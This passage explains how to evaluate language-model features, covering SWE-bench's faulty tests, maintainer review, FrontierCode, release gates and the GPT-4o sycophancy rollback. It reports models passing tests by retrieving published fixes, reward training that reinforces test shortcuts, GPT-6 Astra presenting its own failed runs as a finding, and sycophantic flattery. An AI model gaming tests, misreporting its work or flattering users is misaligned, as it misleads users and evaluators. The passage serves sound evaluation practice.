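Suppose a bug in `order_total` omits the 100-cent charge for avocado. A fail-to-pass test would require a bowl with avocado to cost 1050 cents, and a pass-to-pass test would require two plain bowls to cost 1900 cents. A patch that adds 100 cents to every bowl would pass the first test and fail the second. A patch that charges 100 cents for each extra would pass both tests, even if tofu should cost 150 cents, because neither test includes tofu.

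Many problems in the original benchmark were unfair. In 2024, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's problems for OpenAI, with three developers reviewing each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI discarded every problem in which any reviewer had found a serious fault and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified, which most AI companies then used to report progress in programming.

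### Patches that pass but that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported how four active maintainers of the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason for each rejection. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

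Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

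The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good AI patches as often as they rejected human ones. It is also based on only 47 patches, which give a 95% interval of about 54% to 80% for the acceptance rate. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap would be about 15 to 29 points, so the small sample probably doesn't explain it.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke other code or did not properly resolve the issue. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that failed at the main task. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

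Minor style issues probably don't explain the whole gap. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted any patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this easier standard, but the models' scores by this standard were still only about half their test scores.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and the study covered 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the projects' usual automatic checks. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because missing tests would normally be a reason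 to request changes.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the opposite mistake, in which tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). Most of the faulty problems had tests that required details of one specific solution or checked for features that the description did not mention.

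Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The highest score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement.

Some models passed faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the web framework Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. This information apparently came from material published after the original fix, so the model could pass a test that a good programmer with only the description would probably have failed.

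OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated them and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, working in groups of five, found 249, or 34.1%.

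The audit sorted the faults into four types. The first two examples below come from SWE-bench Verified, the third is the restaurant's tofu problem, and the last comes from SWE-bench Pro:

| Fault | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | An issue asks a diagram tool to read type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. | False fail |
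| Underspecified prompt | An issue reports one missing solution to an equation. The tests also cover two other issues that the same pull request fixed. | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check the price of avocado but not of tofu, so a patch that charges the wrong price for tofu passes. | False pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt shows one space before a vertical bar, but the tests require two. | False fail |

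People and agents differed most on low coverage. It was the most common human verdict for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Low coverage may be easy to overlook because it doesn't make correct patches fail, so a reviewer has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass.

### How both studies can be right

METR also looked for false fails. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%.

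Much of the difference comes from how the two groups chose their samples. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one of the main reasons a strong model would keep failing. If no model can solve the 82 faulty problems, they make up 27% of the failures of a weak model that fails 300 of the 500 problems. Faulty problems make up 59% of the 138 that OpenAI reviewed. As models improve, they solve more of the fair problems, so faulty ones make up a growing share of the failures that remain.

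The two groups also asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a problem's tests would reject correct solutions, whereas METR asked whether the tests had rejected a correct patch that a model had already written. The answers can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. METR's sample was also small, so one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

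Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives a third figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% for the whole benchmark, which it now labels "Flawed". That estimate is lower than the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies, so different samples don't explain every disagreement. Reviewers may also differ on how unfair a test must be before they call it faulty.

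A developer at the restaurant who examines only the sentences that the best version still gets wrong will probably find many bad test cases. This is a good way to find cases to repair, but the share of bad cases in that sample would greatly overstate the share in the whole suite. The sample also contains no false passes.

### Tests that describe one solution

Programmers usually write the tests in a pull request to check one change, not to define success in general. They often write them after a long discussion with the maintainers, and the tests can reflect decisions made in that discussion.

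In an example from the original SWE-bench, a scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to retire the setting instead of making it work. Their test required a warning with specific wording, including the version in which the setting would disappear. OpenAI notes that the maintainers agreed on this wording only in the pull request, which the model cannot see. A model that made the setting work would have solved the problem the user described but failed the test.

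The test was reasonable in its original setting. The maintainers cared about the exact wording of their chosen warning and wanted to know whether it still appeared after later changes. The test became unfair when the benchmark used it to grade people or models who had not taken part in the discussion.

### Tests that record whatever the code does

Tests can also check for the wrong behaviour when their expected answers come from the code itself. In the earlier example, a programmer typed a plus sign in `order_total`, so two bowls cost 952 cents instead of 1900. A language model asked to write a test for this function may produce one that asserts a total of 952. The test passes, so the bug looks like part of the specification, and if another programmer later corrects the function, the test fails.

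Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept the faults that the existing tests missed but that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests from the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it. The model could revise each test for up to six turns, aiming for one that passed on the faulty code. The researchers ran the finished tests on both the faulty and the correct code:

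| On faulty code | On correct code | What the test does | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 8.4–16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 41.4–69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | Is itself wrong or unusable | 15.9–37.0% |

In each project, tests that enforced a fault were at least three times as common as tests that revealed one. Ordinary test-writing tools would make the imbalance worse, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code, which discards those that reveal its faults. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error.

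Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the bad tests through later changes to the projects, and 83 to 91% still enforced their faults at the end. Almost all the others stopped doing so because someone had rewritten the faulty code for another reason.

These percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault, so they are not the share of bad tests in an ordinary project. The faults were artificial, and the experiment assumed that nobody read the tests before accepting them.

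Developers can easily make the same mistake when building an eval for a language-model feature. A developer who wants 300 test cases quickly might run the current version on 300 customer sentences and save its orders as the expected answers. If that version wrongly puts avocado on both bowls, a later version that gets the order right will fail. Developers can use the saved orders to see what has changed between versions, but somebody has to work out the right answers from the customers' sentences and the menu.

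### What happens when passing becomes the goal

Even a low rate of false passes can be a problem if a system keeps trying until the tests pass. Suppose a coding tool writes a correct patch for an easy bug in 50% of attempts and a wrong patch that passes in 5%. One in eleven of its passing patches is wrong. For a hard bug, suppose both figures are 5%. If the tool makes up to ten attempts and keeps the first patch that passes, it will find one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Half of those patches will be wrong, so the user gets a working repair only about 33% of the time. Allowing more attempts makes the tool more likely to find a passing patch, but doesn't make that patch more likely to be correct.

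If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, training reinforces whatever the model did to pass, which may be careful programming or a shortcut that the tests do not detect. The reward model in the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar weakness.

One such shortcut is to look up the answer. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, examined how models had solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), an account of the study by the software vendor Hyrax, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix from the project's version history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

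The model's score dropped by only 14 points, even though it had retrieved the fix in about 55 of every 100 tasks, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without help. Still, 14 points is a large error in a comparison between leading models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the version history.

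Looking up published fixes distorts the benchmark because a company's newest bug has no published fix, though a programmer would be sensible to use one if it existed. Epoch AI prevents these lookups in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by cutting off network access and deleting the later version history.

The restaurant's developer can make this mistake without training anything. If the avocado sentence fails, the developer might add a line to the prompt that explains the phrase "only one with avocado", then do the same for every other failure. Eventually all the test cases pass, but the prompt has become a list of answers to those sentences. A second set of sentences, which the developer never uses when editing the prompt, would show whether the feature has improved for other customers.

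### Asking whether a maintainer would merge it

Newer evals are meant to grade the job itself. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which open-source maintainers set tasks from their own projects and write down what a patch needs before they would merge it. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

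Each task has a rubric. Some items are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and others cover desirable qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of rubric items it satisfies.

Several of the checks address weaknesses in SWE-bench. If a correct patch uses a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to match, so the patch need not fail just because it has no function called `get_annotation`. The model being evaluated must also write its own tests, and these must fail on the original code, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the patch may change and how many lines it may add. An LLM judge then assesses qualities that code cannot easily check.

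In one task, the model has to write a new function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But the patch scores zero under the maintainer's rubric. If somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of this warning will go to the new place.

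Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug is in a similar part, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These are average rubric scores, so they do not measure the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

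Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it scores its own coding model, SWE-2, on the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used an earlier version to advertise the model. The new version does not obviously favour SWE-2, which came third of eight models on the earlier version and sixth on FrontierCode 2.0. But Cognition said at the benchmark's launch that it did not plan to publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data. This also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, its page for the previous version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes its scores from Cognition.

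### Comparing models with a company's own staff

Epoch AI applied the same idea to work other than programming. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. None of the models met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

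A model can do much of a task and still fail it. In an earlier round described in Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two best models satisfied 65% of the rubric items on average, but staff would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The items that a model satisfies may also be the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Such a report could satisfy many items about structure and presentation while reaching a false conclusion.

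Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. This leaves the tasks that models still fail, so the average score is a poor measure of how much of Epoch AI's work they can do. The results also reflect the standards of a single employer.

### The price of human standards

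An eval that relies on expert judgement takes far more work than one that reuses existing tests. The maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each of the original 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total. Part of that time went into testing the rubrics. The maintainers tried to get a good score with a deliberately bad patch, then wrote a valid patch in an unusual way to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it.

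Human review can still miss faults. OpenAI's 2024 screening involved about 5,100 reviews, but the later audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems that remained.

Experts also disagree about what counts as good work. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had merged, although they thought those patches were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. A rubric makes the standard explicit and lets evaluators apply it to every model, but another maintainer of the same project might have written a different rubric.

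A restaurant can copy METR's method on a smaller scale. The developer takes 50 of the feature's orders that the automatic grader accepted, 50 that it rejected and 50 that waiters took from similar messages. An experienced employee sees each customer's message beside the order, without knowing where the order came from, and decides whether to send it to the kitchen. At two minutes per order, this takes five hours. Orders that the grader accepted but the reviewer rejects are possible false passes, and the reverse are possible false fails. If the reviewer also rejects 5 of the waiters' 50 orders, the developer should look at those before blaming the model for a similar rejection rate.

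## Testing a feature before release and after

The restaurant's checks differ greatly in cost. A unit test of `order_total` runs in milliseconds, while an employee needs about five hours to review 150 orders. The developer therefore runs the cheap checks constantly and saves the expensive ones for decisions that need them. For the ordering feature, the whole process might look like this:

1. Unit tests check the surrounding code, with fixed text in place of the model's output.
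2. Code checks every order against the schema and the restaurant's rules, both in tests and in live use.
3. The developer collects test cases, mainly from real failures.
4. The eval runs each case one or more times.
5. Code grades the orders, and an LLM judge grades the confirmation messages. The developer has already compared the judge with human graders.
6. The developer compares the results with a release rule written in advance.
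7. After release, the developer monitors live use and turns new failures into test cases.

The rule checks can stop an order for 200 bowls or for an item that isn't on the menu. But OrderBench showed that an order can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, so the developer also needs test cases with known answers.

### Reading failures before writing graders

To choose those cases, the developer has to know how the feature actually fails. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call this work the most important activity in evals. It starts from traces. A trace is the full record of one interaction, including the customer's message, the prompt, the model's output and what the software did with it. The procedure is simple but slow:

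1. Collect a representative set of traces. If the feature has no customers yet, write or generate realistic messages and run them.
2. Have someone who knows the job, such as an experienced waiter, read each trace and describe any problem in plain words. Social scientists call this open coding.
3. Group similar notes into categories and count the failures in each, which is called axial coding.
4. Read more traces until they stop revealing new kinds of failure.

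A common rule of thumb is to read at least 100 traces, then stop when about 20 more have added no new category. Suppose the waiter reads 100 orders and finds problems in 22 of them:

| Problem | Orders | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A change for one bowl applied to all of them | 9 | Adds test cases with known correct orders |
| A discontinued soup accepted | 6 | Fixes the code that loads the menu and adds a unit test |
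| A long-winded confirmation message | 4 | Tracks message length |
| An allergy missing from the order | 3 | Changes the prompt and adds cases to the allergy suite |

A guide from Langfuse, which makes software for recording traces, ends with a similar choice for each category: fix the problem, measure it with a grader, or just monitor it. The soup error doesn't need an LLM judge, because it comes from an old menu file, and a unit test can stop it from coming back.

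A developer who had started with a rubric might have spent the day defining "friendly tone", which caused none of the 22 problems. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says that writing the rubric before looking at any data is a common mistake. This fits the criteria drift in the EvalGen study, which Shankar also worked on. Software can do some of the sorting. Husain describes a tool that, as a person makes notes, updates the list of categories and searches earlier traces for each new pattern, but somebody still has to read the traces.

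Counting failures in a random sample can also miss rare ones. A failure that affects 1% of orders has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces (0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer should therefore also search for conversations that mention allergies, refunds or complaints, and keep those out of the counts because they aren't a random sample.

### Regression evals and capability evals

Anthropic's January 2026 guide distinguishes regression evals, which check that a feature can still do what it used to do, from capability evals, which measure what it can't yet do reliably. A regression eval should have a pass rate close to 100%, so that a drop indicates the feature has gotten worse. A capability eval should start with a low pass rate, because a suite that the feature already passes can't show improvement.

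At the restaurant, the ten most common orders belong in the regression suite. The capability suite might contain office lunches in which six people order at once and two change their minds. When a new model handles those orders reliably, the developer moves them to the regression suite and looks for harder ones. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

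A low score on a capability eval can also mean that the eval is broken. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. If a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that some output can pass.

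A test suite also needs both cases where the feature should act and cases where it should not. When Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web when it should, it had to include questions that Claude should answer without searching, or the tests would have favoured a model that searched for everything. Similarly, if the restaurant's suite contains only ambiguous orders, for which asking a clarifying question counts as a pass, the developer may end up with a feature that questions every customer. Including clear orders, for which asking a question counts as a failure, prevents this.

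### How often to run each check

Assume that each trial takes three model calls: one for the order, one for the confirmation message and one for the judge. A plausible schedule would be:

| When | What runs | Trials | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Unit tests, and rule checks on 500 saved outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Every change to a prompt or setting | 100 cases once each | 100 | 300 |
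| Every night | 100 common orders three times, 40 past failures five times, 50 hard orders twice | 600 | 1,800 |
| Before a release | 300 held-out sentences on the old and new versions, 300 allergy requests on the new one | 900 | 2,700 |

In a month with 60 prompt changes and four releases, this adds up to 82,800 calls. If each call costs a fifth of a cent, the bill is about $166. Reading 100 traces at two minutes each takes more than three hours, so for a small feature like this one, people's time probably costs more than the model calls.

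With saved outputs, developers can test the code after every change without calling the model. Bhardwaj uses the same idea to check recorded agent traces at no extra model cost. The method works when the developer has changed only the code that processes the model's output. It can't show how the model would respond to a new prompt.

An agent that works for an hour on each task needs a smaller set of test cases. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares fourteen ways, including random choice, to pick a subset without running the agent or using its past results. Other teams wait longer for results. According to Anthropic (2026), one eval system built from real users' projects gives quality, cost and error figures for each change of model in under six hours.

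If each nightly run has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm when nothing has changed, the developer will get about 18 false alarms a year. The developer can rerun the failed cases before investigating, provided that they consider the second result alongside the first instead of replacing it.

Each trial should also start from a clean state. If the test system keeps the basket from the previous trial, one wrong order can distort later results. Leftover data can also give a model an unfair advantage. Anthropic found that Claude gained one on some internal tasks by reading the version history from earlier trials.

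### Deciding on a release

For the restaurant, the release rule combines an overall pass rate with a separate requirement for allergies. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a rule of this kind in use on a company's marketing assistant. It has five measures, each with its own threshold:

| Measure | Required for release |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | at least 80% |
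| Context kept over several turns of research | at least 90% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers citing evidence, where the task requires it | at least 80% |

A version that meets all five thresholds goes ahead. The system rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, and sends the remaining versions to a person. The test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios over 38 runs, partly from problems that staff found while using the assistant.

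The rule rejected two versions that it would have released without the evidence measure. The LLM judge also agreed poorly with the rule's verdicts (a kappa of 0.13), partly because the reply alone doesn't show whether it arrived late or came from the wrong part of the system. Maiorano evaluated a single system over four weeks of internal use, so the thresholds are no guide for other products. For example, a 95% safety threshold would let the restaurant release a version that mishandled one allergy request in twenty.

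Even a version that passes its tests can go to a few customers first. If the restaurant takes 500 orders a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, it will take 12 days to collect 300 orders. A trial like this quickly reveals serious failures, but it takes longer to detect a small decline in quality.

Live orders have no answer key, but customers' replies to the read-back supply a partial one. When a customer answers "No, only one with avocado", the developer learns that the order was wrong and usually what it should have been. A rise in such corrections is a useful warning sign, although some customers will confirm without reading. Complaints and refunds reveal some of the errors that the read-back missed. The developer can also have the judge grade a small random sample of each day's messages.

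### When behaviour changes but the code does not

The nightly run is useful even when nobody has edited anything. The company that hosts the model may update its software or the model itself, and it will eventually retire the model and force the restaurant to switch. Customers' orders change too. In December, customers may start ordering for office parties, and a test suite built from summer lunch orders will then overstate the success rate.

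Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most probable token, depending partly on the batch size.

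Anthropic's evals did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evals. Its remedies included making evals more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers, since a test that bypasses the router can't detect a routing error.

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its servers, but they can watch for changes from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a one-letter prompt. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token, and some services return it for the most likely tokens. The method has four steps:

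1. Send the letter "x" at regular intervals, and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Average each token's log probability over a batch of requests, because rounding makes the values fluctuate.
3. Measure how far the averages have moved between two batches.
4. Check whether chance could explain the movement.

If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two batches, and *n* is the number of tokens, the movement is

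*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Suppose one token's average goes from −1.0 to −1.4 and another's from −2.0 to −1.8. Then *S* is (0.4 + 0.2)/2, or 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is large, the software shuffles all the responses into two random groups, calculates *S* again, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.3 or more, the model has probably changed.

One letter is enough because most changes, such as further training, alter weights throughout the model and so affect its probabilities on almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They scored each method by the probability that it would give a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one:

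| Method | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of generated texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1. A score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

The researchers then sent hourly requests to 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months. They flagged only very large jumps and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI models. A host may therefore change how it serves an open-weight model without changing the model's name. No provider confirmed a particular change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

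The method works only where a service returns log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter did. It can't distinguish a worse model from a harmless change of hardware. It would also probably have missed Anthropic's routing bug in its early weeks, because a fault in 0.8% of requests affects an hourly probe only about once in five days. The restaurant should run its nightly suite at once when an alarm goes off, but it shouldn't assume that nothing has changed just because there has been no alarm.

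### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Large companies with many evals still release faults that their users find first. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

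OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the measurements before launch looked good. The company had run evals of maths, coding, chat quality, personality and safety. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while others kept the old one. The test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

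No eval in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over those impressions and released the update.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and OpenAI believes this helped make the model more agreeable. The test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. Users who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up both in training and in the test, so a larger test would probably have produced the same result with greater statistical confidence.

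OpenAI added sycophancy evals to its launch process and said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a longer episode in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the product. The company published its own account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April 2026, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) linked to it the next day. It traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

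| Change | In effect | What the checks before release showed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | No decline in the evals used |

The lower reasoning setting was a misjudgement more than a failure of measurement. Anthropic's evals had shown a small loss of quality, which the company thought users would accept in return for speed. Users said they would rather have the better answers and choose the faster setting themselves for simple tasks. An eval can measure quality and speed, but it can't determine which one customers prefer.

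An ordinary bug made Claude seem forgetful and repeat itself. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to save money and time, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' daily use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. To catch it, a test would have had to simulate more than an hour of inactivity and then continue for several turns, because the first deletion was correct.

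To make Claude write less, the instruction limited it to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evals and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect. One eval then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. A drop that small is easy to miss. With the variance in the earlier comparison of two prompts, the restaurant would need about 760 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop.

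Anthropic now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact version that customers have, instead of the one for testing new features.

### How developers test in practice

Published studies suggest that most teams do much less than this. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, at organisations ranging from start-ups to very large companies:

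| Practice | People who described it |
|---|---|
| Feedback from users | 17 |
| Evaluation by experts | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |

Only three of the 19 people interviewed used LLM judges, though the interviews took place in early 2025 and the share may well be higher now. The most common complaint, from 17 people, was that they couldn't turn results into improvements. One described getting a score of 4.6 out of 10 and not knowing why. The cause could be the prompt, the model, the settings or the retrieved documents. Reading traces helps to find it because the trace of a bad soup order, unlike its score, includes the old menu.

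Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined code instead of asking people. Of 157 open-source agent projects, 87.3% had conventional tests, but only 49.7% had evals, benchmarks or tests that simulate an attack. Just 5.1% had tests of hostile inputs, such as a web page containing hidden instructions for the agent. These figures cover only public repositories, so they omit private evals. A project with one weak eval also counts the same as one with hundreds.

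People still do much of the grading. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of the teams it studied relied on human evaluation. Its interviews suggest this is because, in regulated industries, building a set of test cases can take months and some results arrive late. A team running an AI agent for insurance, for example, may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examined 99 reports by university students who had built language-model applications and found a mix of exploratory testing, unit testing and repeated adjustment of prompts.

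These teams have no agreed standard for when they have tested enough. Huo and colleagues note that developers often inspect agents' traces while debugging but rarely turn what they find into automatic tests. Code coverage doesn't show whether testing is sufficient, because a single test can run every line of the ordering feature with only one input sentence.

### The dispute over ordinary testing

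Practitioners disagree about how much of this work is ordinary software testing. Google's guidance for web developers treats most of it as ordinary testing. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* describes evals as tests that need different techniques, and says readers' testing expertise "carries over directly". A companion page, *Your mental model for AI testing*, arranges evals in familiar layers. Rule-based checks and an LLM judge run during daily development, larger regression tests check quality at scale, and people do the final acceptance test.

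*The Testing Pyramid Inverts for AI*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that unit tests are the wrong place to put effort when testing language-model features. Programmers traditionally write many unit tests and few tests of the whole system. The post recommends putting more effort into testing the whole feature and the points where the model calls other software, because every individual part can pass its tests even when the model picks the wrong tool. It concludes that a team with 200 unit tests and 5 evals has its priorities backwards.

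The two sides differ less than they seem to. The post still recommends running unit tests on every change for retries, parsing and other surrounding code, and Chrome's guidance does not suggest comparing a model's answer with one fixed string. The post's argument that tests, unlike live requests, run on a lightly loaded system is also weak, because a test that calls a hosted model shares the provider's servers with other customers.

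The company cases partly support both positions. Claude Code's memory bug was in ordinary code, and Xiong and colleagues found that agent projects test such code too little, so neglecting unit tests would be a mistake. But no unit test could have revealed that GPT-4o flattered people. Experience with testing helps a developer choose awkward inputs, isolate trials and keep a test for every old bug. It helps less with interpreting a pass rate of 93% or measuring a judge's errors, which conventional testers rarely have to do.

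Other teams rely mainly on daily use. Claude Code began with feedback from employees and users, and Anthropic added evals later. According to notes Willison published in July 2026, the team still gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and releases only those they keep using. Van der Maden and colleagues defend informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models, not a stopgap until better metrics arrive. OpenAI's experience supports this view, since its testers' vague unease was a better guide than the numbers.

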